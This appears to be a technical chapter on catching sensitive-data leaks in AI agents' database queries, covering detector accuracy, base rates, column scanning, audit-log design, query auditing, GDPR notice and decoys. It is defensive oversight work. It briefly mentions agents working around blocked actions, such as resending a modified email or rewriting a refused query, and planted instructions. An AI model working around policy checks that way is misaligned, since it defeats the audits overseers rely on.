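
Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and use the text around a value as well as the value itself. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sorts text into eight categories, including names, addresses and secrets, or leaves it unmarked. Privacy Filter can run on a laptop, so a company can check its data without sending it to another firm.

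| Value | Mark a detector can use | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | An @ sign and a domain | A company's public contact address |
| Card number | Length and checksum | One in ten random numbers of that length |
| API key with a fixed prefix | The prefix | A sample key from a manual |
| API key without a prefix | Randomness | Order identifiers and digests |
| Password chosen by a person | None | Ordinary words |
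| Person's name | None | Places, products and companies |
| Diagnosis | None | The same word in a product description |

A query can also transform a value before returning it, which can remove the pattern, checksum or context that a detector needs. When de Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on personal data and secrets in unusual formats, it found as little as 63% of the sensitive text.

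### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) compared nine secret scanners on 194 credentials in code that one organisation's web applications sent to users' browsers. TruffleHog, a widely used scanner, found only 71 of the 194 (36.6% recall), even with extra rules for the most common types of credential in the collection. It raised 8 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that were right, was 89.9%.

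SecretFinder found 63 credentials but raised 1,402 false alarms because it mistook file hashes and internal identifiers for keys. A database full of random identifiers would probably cause similar false alarms. The best of the nine scanners found 77.8% of the credentials with 24 false alarms. It was also the only one to find the three user passwords, which match no standard pattern and can be recognised only from the surrounding code. However, Gorijala developed this scanner, and the data come from a single organisation.

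Privacy Filter did well on secrets in source code, with a recall of 96.5% and a precision of about 75%. Code contains many clues, such as a variable called `password` just before the value. In a separate test on invented sentences, it found 70.8% of secrets when a description came just before them and 36.1% when the secret stood alone.

A cell in a query result is much closer to the second case. The detector is more likely to classify a value correctly if the program also gives it the column name. The program should use the stored name where it can, because a query that labels `key_value` as `ref` hides what the column contains.

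Personal data cause more false alarms. *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026) examined web pages reached through links in text messages. A language model flagged personal data in 1,958 JSON payloads, the structured data behind such pages, and human reviewers confirmed 148, or 7.6%. The model often flagged public information such as a company's contact details, despite instructions to ignore them. This is probably the closest published equivalent to checking query results, since JSON payloads and query results both consist of named fields with short values.

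Numbers also commonly cause false alarms. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports a precision of only 23% to 25% for Presidio, a free detector originally from Microsoft, because it flagged numbers in the maths as identifiers. Sales tables contain far more numbers than a tutoring session, so they may trigger more false alarms.

Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI Privacy Filter on 32 data sets, many of them synthetic. The filter did best on email addresses and phone numbers, with average F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76, and worst on people's names, at 0.40. Names vary by language and culture much more than the format of email addresses does.

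Recall also depends on what the labels count as sensitive. On one synthetic data set, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92.3% of social security numbers according to Hsu and Berlin's labels but 23.7% according to the original ones, with identical output. The original labels counted many numbers with nothing around them to indicate their type, whereas Hsu and Berlin counted a number only if it had some context. A company that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own tables, with labels that follow its own policy.

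### When leaks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 queries a day, and 20 of them return data that the user shouldn't see. A detector that catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other queries would raise 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

| | Queries | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20 | 18 |
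| Other queries | 99,980 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,018 |

Only 18 of the 1,018 alerts (1.8%) are real, and two leaks cause no alert. If checking an alert takes two minutes, reviewing one day's alerts takes 34 hours. The company could instead block every flagged query automatically, but then about 1,000 legitimate questions would fail each day.

Let π be the share of queries that leak, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

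rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Because π is tiny here, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the recall r. Raising the recall to 100% would add only two real alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alerts and leave 118, of which 18 (15%) would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 5,550 ordinary queries.

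A false alarm rate of 0.1% is achievable for some types of data. Hsu and Berlin adjusted four detectors so that each would wrongly flag at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the three that covered card numbers found between 56.8% and 97.6% of them in one synthetic data set. But the limit applied to each category separately, so a detector that checks for 12 categories could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of queries, and the company would again have more than a thousand false alarms a day.

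Published scores often don't reflect this problem because secrets make up so much of the test data. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a trained classifier on a sample of 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. If its precision and recall were both 98.5%, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless strings. With that error rate on the company's 100,000 queries, the same classifier would catch nearly all 20 leaks but raise about 1,500 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 98.5% to 1.3%.

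Not every false alarm would need separate attention. Agents run similar queries repeatedly, so one column of order identifiers might cause hundreds of alerts a day. Someone could examine that column once, record that it is harmless and stop the alerts, though the company would then in effect be using the detector to classify columns.

### Finding columns that nobody has labelled

Detectors are much more useful for finding sensitive columns than for catching leaking queries, because sensitive columns are more common. Suppose the company has 2,000 unlabelled columns, 100 of them sensitive. A detector with the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 sensitive columns and 19 harmless ones, so 83% of its alerts are correct. Someone has to review those 109 columns only once, whereas the query detector would produce 1,018 alerts every day.

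A whole column also gives better evidence than a single value. A random number has a one in ten chance of passing the checksum used for payment cards, but the chance that 20 random numbers all pass is one in 10²⁰. A person should still check the column, because other numbers, such as the IMEI numbers of mobile phones, use the same checksum.

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, use the rest of the table as context for classifying a column. A language model first receives the column's name and five of its values and identifies their type, such as address or phone number. If that type could be sensitive, the model then examines the other columns and some sample rows to judge whether this column is sensitive. People's home addresses would count as sensitive, for example, while the addresses of company offices might not.

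Telkamp and Hulsebos tested the method on 2,061 hand-labelled columns from real tables. It reached a recall of 94%, compared with 63% for commercial tools, and the second step greatly reduced false alarms. The test covered personal data, so it doesn't show how well the method would find a column like `key_value`. The model also has to read some of the data, so a company that uses this method should run the model on its own machines, as Telkamp and Hulsebos did with several open models.

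*Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026) describes a system that found between 86.7% and 96.1% of the personal data in mobile app databases, depending on the type. Its precision was as low as 50% for postal addresses, though there were only 12 real ones to find. Such false alarms are tolerable in a monthly scan where a person makes the final decision.

Sensitive data can go unnoticed for years in a widely used collection. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages that researchers have used to test document software since 2015. It found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US social security numbers.

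No single detector is likely to find everything. *PIIBench* (2026) tested eight published systems on 48 types of personal data, and all scored an F1 below 0.14, largely because each was built for only a few of the types. A company can combine several detectors for a scan, where speed matters less than it does when answering a question. Even then, the scan would probably miss the door codes that customers write in the shop's delivery notes. A door code looks like any other four-digit number, so somebody who knows how the shop uses the column has to spot the problem.

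### Detection as a second layer

Once a scan has found a sensitive column, the administrator can take it off the agent's allowlist, and the shop no longer needs a detector to check every result for its values. The agent still has to read some columns that may contain anything, such as support messages. Running the detector only on these columns avoids false alarms from order numbers and identifiers elsewhere. The program can also mask the suspicious part of a message and pass on the rest, so the user loses only a few words to a false alarm instead of the whole answer.

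The shop can detect its own API keys more accurately than by guessing from their appearance. It could give every new key a fixed prefix, which makes a pattern search reliable. If it already stores a SHA-256 digest of each key, the program can check for keys without having a copy of them. It splits the returned text into words, hashes each one and looks it up in the list of digests. A match almost certainly means that the text contains a real key, so the program can block the value without asking anyone.

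Exact matching would catch EXAMPLE-KEY-7F3A in the customer's support message. It wouldn't catch a key that the customer had mistyped or a query had altered, or a password for another company's service. A classifier such as Privacy Filter might recognise some of those, but de Bourcy and colleagues recommend it only as one of several layers of protection. They warn that it can miss credentials in new formats and flag harmless hashes.

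## Audit logs: what they record and what they can show

If a key leaks despite every other control, the shop has to find out whose key it was, who received it and whether anyone has used it. An audit log is a lasting record of who ran each query, when they ran it and what data it accessed. It can help answer these questions if it contains the right fields.

### A record of the account manager's query

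Suppose the shop hadn't yet restricted `key_value` when the account manager's agent sent its query for `k.*`. A full record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-11-30 10:14:07 UTC |
| End user | `lena.voss`, account manager |
| Agent and session | `sales-agent`, session 4821 |
| Request | "Which customers who ordered last week use our API, and when did they last use it?" |
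| SQL as executed | `SELECT DISTINCT c.name, k.* FROM customers c …` (in full) |
| Database account | `shop_agent` |
| Columns in the output | `customers.name` and `api_keys.key_id`, `customer_id`, `key_value`, `last_used` |
| Other columns read | `customers.customer_id`, `orders.customer_id`, `orders.order_date` |
| Rows returned | 2, from `api_keys` rows 1 and 2 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 12 |

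The record identifies the exposed keys by their `key_id`, so it doesn't contain the keys themselves.

Rules change, so a reviewer needs to know which policy version applied to a query to tell whether the query broke the rules or the rules were wrong. A sample record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes the policy version. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, treats an agent's permissions as separate from its identity, because a name alone doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do.

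If a program makes a decision in one place and logs it in another, a developer can forget the logging step or log the wrong details. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes an authorisation system that avoids this by creating each decision and its record together.

The shop should log refused queries as well. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent then sends a modified version with a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the second email can't tell whether the agent was working around the policy. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites a query that the database refused and the log records only the rewritten one.

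A log that keeps only the SQL text and the service account contains much less:

```
2026-11-30 10:14:07 UTC  shop_agent
SELECT DISTINCT c.name, k.* FROM customers c ...
```

The agent uses `shop_agent` for every user, so this entry doesn't identify the account manager. Without the request and the session, a reviewer can't tell whether the user asked for the keys, the model included them by mistake, or a stored message influenced it. The reviewer also needs the table's columns as they were on 30 November to expand `k.*`, and the data as it was then to identify the two customers.

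Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, checking the rule that account managers may not read `key_value` requires the reader's role and the columns read, and the short log contains neither.

Bytebase, which sells database tools, recommends giving each type of agent its own identity and logging which user each query served. In PostgreSQL, the agent's program can put its session number in a setting called `application_name`, which the database can add to its log entries. A reviewer can then match those entries with the program's fuller record. The client chooses the setting's value, so it doesn't prove who sent the query.

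### What a database can log by itself

PostgreSQL's ordinary statement log is off by default. If an administrator sets it to `mod`, it records changes to data and structure but no SELECT statements, so the query for `k.*` would leave no entry. The `all` setting records SELECT statements too, but each line starts with only a time and a process number unless the administrator adds the account name.

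pgAudit, an open-source extension for PostgreSQL, can log reads of a particular column. The administrator creates a role that nobody uses to log in, and its permissions determine what pgAudit records:

```sql
CREATE ROLE auditor;
GRANT SELECT (key_value) ON api_keys TO auditor;
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET pgaudit.role = 'auditor';
```

In new sessions, any query from `shop_agent` that reads `key_value` now produces an entry, and a query that reads only `last_used` doesn't. Because the setting applies only to `shop_agent`, the shop's own software can check customers' keys all day without filling the log. With row counts switched on, the entry for the account manager's query would look like this:

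```
AUDIT: OBJECT,1,1,READ,SELECT,TABLE,public.api_keys,
"SELECT DISTINCT c.name, k.* FROM customers c ...",<not logged>,2
```

The entry names the table but not the column, so if `auditor` covered several columns of `api_keys`, a reviewer would have to work out which one the query read. A new column such as `webhook_secret` produces no entries until somebody adds it to the columns `auditor` covers. pgAudit also can't reliably audit superusers.

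pgAudit records statements that run inside a function, even when the function builds them from pieces of text. It should therefore record when a function running with its owner's rights reads `key_value`, which column grants and gateways can both miss.

Oracle's database has a feature called fine-grained auditing, which can also raise an alert. A policy for the shop could read:

```sql
BEGIN
  DBMS_FGA.ADD_POLICY(
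    object_schema  => 'SHOP',
    object_name    => 'API_KEYS',
    policy_name    => 'key_value_read',
    audit_column   => 'KEY_VALUE',
    handler_schema => 'SECURITY',
    handler_module => 'ALERT_KEY_READ');
END;
/
```

The administrator writes the handler, a function that can, for example, send an email. According to Oracle's *Value-Based Auditing with Fine-Grained Audit Policies*, the database calls the handler after processing the first matching row. A policy on a salary column also applies to a query that only counts employees who earn more than 4,500, because the query uses the column in a condition. An administrator can limit a policy to certain rows, or to queries that use several named columns together, such as `name` and `salary`.

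Oracle's *Auditing access to your sensitive data is now simpler and more precise* recommends a newer form of column auditing for most purposes in version 23ai and later. Companies still need fine-grained auditing to run handlers or to audit based on row values.

| | Statement log | pgAudit with an audit role | Oracle fine-grained auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query for `last_used` only | Entry | No entry | No entry |
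| Query for `k.*` | Entry with the text | Entry that names `api_keys` | Entry under the policy's name |
| Alert | Needs a program that watches the log | Needs a program that watches the log | Built-in handler |

None of the three includes the user's request or the agent's reason for the query, so the program that runs the agent has to record them.

### Which past queries disclosed a record

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks the shop whether anyone has seen her API key. If the log contains row identifiers, an administrator can search for hers. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) points out that hospital applications often log pairs of users and patients, which makes this kind of search easy. It is much harder with a log of SQL text.

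Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues (2004), in *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database*, built a system for the harder case. It logs the text of every query with the time, user and purpose, and it saves every change to the data in extra tables, so that an auditor can reconstruct the database as it was at any moment. The auditor then describes the data in question:

```
DURING 2026-11-30 TO 2026-12-04
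AUDIT key_value
FROM api_keys
WHERE customer_id = 101
```

The system first discards queries that can't be relevant, such as those that don't use `key_value` or ran at another time. It then tests the rest against the reconstructed data.

The test depends on whether a row made a difference. Write Q(D) for the result of query Q on database D. A row t is indispensable to Q if

Q(D) ≠ Q(D \ {t}),

that is, if removing the row changes the result. A query is suspicious if it uses all the audited columns and one of the audited rows is indispensable to it. The query for `k.*` meets both conditions, because without Ana's row in `api_keys` it would return only Tom Becker. The version that selects `k.last_used` doesn't use `key_value`, so it isn't suspicious.

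Agrawal and colleagues apply the test to the rows underlying averages, totals and other aggregates. Otherwise, an employee who earned exactly the average salary would seem not to have contributed to the average.

This test shows whether a query used a record, not whether the answer revealed a value. A security engineer checking for duplicate keys might run `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT key_value) FROM api_keys`. The query reads both keys and counts as suspicious for both customers, but the answer is 2, which reveals neither key.

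The test can also miss a disclosure. `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE salary > 60000` returns Omar Haddad and Priya Nair. Removing Maya Lindqvist's row wouldn't change that result, so the query isn't suspicious for her salary. But anyone who knows she works there can infer that she earns no more than 60,000.

A stricter standard, perfect privacy, would flag this query because it considers every possible state of the database, including one in which Maya earns 65,000. Goyal, Gupta and Gupta write in *A Unified Audit Expression Model for Auditing SQL Queries* that audits ignoring the actual data in this way are computationally intractable for many types of query.

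Agrawal and colleagues judge each query in isolation. One query could list names with staff numbers and another salaries with staff numbers, and neither would use both `name` and `salary`. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) extended the test to batches of queries. A batch is suspicious if some of its queries share an indispensable row with the audited data and together use all the audited columns. They found an efficient algorithm for this test on the actual data, but showed that the version which ignores the data is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Their 2008 paper, *Auditing SQL Queries*, gives a looser definition that a program can check efficiently for a large class of queries. As Goyal and colleagues describe this definition, a batch needs to use only one of the audited columns, so the test flags more harmless queries.

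These methods also flag a query for the company's total payroll as a possible disclosure of every employee's salary, whether or not other answers make it possible to work out a salary from the total. Telling those cases apart requires query auditing that tries to solve for individual values from the combined answers.

The right definition depends on the investigation. Goyal and colleagues let the auditor set a threshold, such as a minimum number of records read. The shop would set it at one for API keys, but 100 might be more useful for email addresses, which support staff look up all day.

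Keeping old versions of the data slows updates. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, updating every row of a table took about ten times as long, and updating a single row took about three times as long. Read queries needed only the log entry. The tests ran on an 800 MHz computer, so the ratios are more informative than the times. The tables of old versions would also preserve keys that the shop had since revoked. Leaving `key_value` out of them would avoid this, and the auditor could still replay the account manager's query, because its join and date condition don't depend on the key.

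### From the log to new keys and a breach notice

An administrator who reviews the log on Friday 4 December finds the account manager's query. The full record shows that the query returned rows 1 and 2 of `api_keys`. With only the short record, the administrator could run the query again, but the result would be wrong if anyone had changed the orders or keys since Monday. If the shop can't reconstruct Monday's data, it has to treat every key in the table as exposed. That is easy with two customers, but with 10,000 it would mean thousands of support requests.

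The administrator should also search for other reads of the column, since a model that wrote `k.*` once has probably done so before.

The next step is to replace the keys. Tom Becker's key had been idle since 14 September, so the shop can revoke it immediately with little risk of interrupting his software. Ana Ruiz used hers on 28 November, so revoking it without warning could stop her software, but leaving it active gives anyone with a copy more time to use it. The shop could issue her a new key and accept the old one for a few more hours, unless there are signs of misuse. If the query had returned password hashes instead, the shop would require new passwords.

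The shop's API server has its own log, which should show whether either key has been used since 10:14 on Monday. Any request made with Tom's long-idle key would be suspicious, and so would any request made with Ana's key from an unfamiliar address.

The shop then has to decide whether the law requires notice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the shop is established in the EU or offers goods to people there. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure to an unauthorised person. A key linked to Ana Ruiz is data about her, and it may give access to her order history, so the leak probably counts as a breach.

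Article 33 requires a company to notify its data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it misses the 72 hours, it must explain why, and if it doesn't have all the facts yet, it can supply them in stages. Article 34 requires it to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is high, with exceptions such as when strong encryption makes the data unreadable. The company must document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

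The 72 hours start when the shop becomes aware of the breach, not when the query ran. In their guidance, European regulators interpret awareness as reasonable certainty that a breach has occurred. If the administrator confirms the exposure at 15:00 on Friday, the deadline is 15:00 on Monday 7 December. A slow review doesn't make the notice late, but the GDPR separately requires adequate security. If another company runs the agent for the shop, that company must report a breach to the shop without undue delay.

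Suppose the keys reached only the account manager's session and a model provider bound by contract, and the API log shows no unfamiliar requests. The shop could then reasonably conclude that the leak is unlikely to put Ana and Tom at risk, and document its reasons. If a stranger had used Ana's key to download her orders, the shop would have to notify the authority and perhaps Ana. Without a record of who received the keys, the shop would find it much harder to justify not reporting the leak.

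### Alerts and decoy records

An audit log doesn't stop the read. In this case, four days passed before anyone noticed.

The shop can shorten that delay by sending an alert whenever an agent reads a credential column. Almost no legitimate request needs such a column, so nearly every one of these alerts deserves attention, whereas content detection produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Once the shop has restricted the column, it should also send an alert when the database blocks an attempt to read it, because that attempt may be the first sign of a planted instruction.

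Even a fast alert may come too late, since a program can use a stolen key within seconds. The shop could suspend an exposed key automatically, but then one careless query would interrupt Ana's software. A reasonable compromise is to suspend the key only if a request using it comes from an unfamiliar address. Keys that expire quickly also limit the damage.

Important entries are also hard to find in a large log. pgAudit's developers warn that it can generate an "enormous volume" of entries. If agents run 100,000 queries a day and each joins three tables, a log with one entry per table grows by 300,000 entries a day. A log limited to reads of credential columns keeps the important entries visible, and the shop can store the complete log separately for investigations.

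A decoy record can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. The shop could add an invented customer with an API key that no real software uses. Any read of that row is suspicious, and an attempt to use the key would prove that a copy had left the database. An older Oracle tutorial, *Using Fine-Grained Auditing*, puts a decoy in a table of payment details so that a query for the whole table triggers an audit entry.

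Decoys catch broad queries better than narrow ones. The account manager's query would have missed a decoy customer with no orders that week. The shop could give the decoy some orders, but they would distort the shop's sales figures unless they totaled zero. Even then, they would add to a count of orders.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

An employee might ask the agent, "Whose key is EXAMPLE-KEY-7F3A?" The agent would copy the key from the question into a SQL condition, and the log would store it with the rest of the query. PostgreSQL's manual warns that logged statements may contain plaintext passwords, and Oracle warns that its audit records may include sensitive data, such as card information, in clear text.

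When a program uses a parameterised query, PostgreSQL's statement log includes the parameter values in full by default, while pgAudit leaves them out. Both still record a value that an agent writes directly into the query, so the gateway should replace such values with a placeholder before it logs the text. It also has to remove them from the user's question, for example by checking each word against the shop's stored digests of its keys.

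Query results are even more likely to contain secrets. A log needs row identifiers and column names, but rarely the values. Agrawal and colleagues point out that storing results would also add a lot of work and still miss some disclosures, because an average doesn't show which records it came from.

Some investigations need the full text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete log as a high-value target and suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the company keeps the data. McDaniel warns in *AI Insider Threat* (2026) that an agent that finds a key in a log can act as somebody else. The shop's agents should therefore have no access to the audit log.

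Deleting old entries conflicts with keeping a complete history. Lu and Miklau (2008) propose rules that hide individual values or remove whole records while leaving the rest of the history available for audits. *aiAuthZ* (2026) combines deletion with protection against tampering. Each entry contains a hash, computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ),

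where i is the entry's number and rᵢ holds the decision and a digest of the sensitive content. The content itself sits in separate encrypted fields, which the system clears after the retention period. The hashes don't depend on those fields, so an auditor can still verify the chain. A digest isn't enough protection for a salary, though, because salaries are easy to guess.

If someone edits or deletes an entry, the hash chain no longer matches. A person with full control of the log could recompute every hash after the change, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that person can't alter. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a query.
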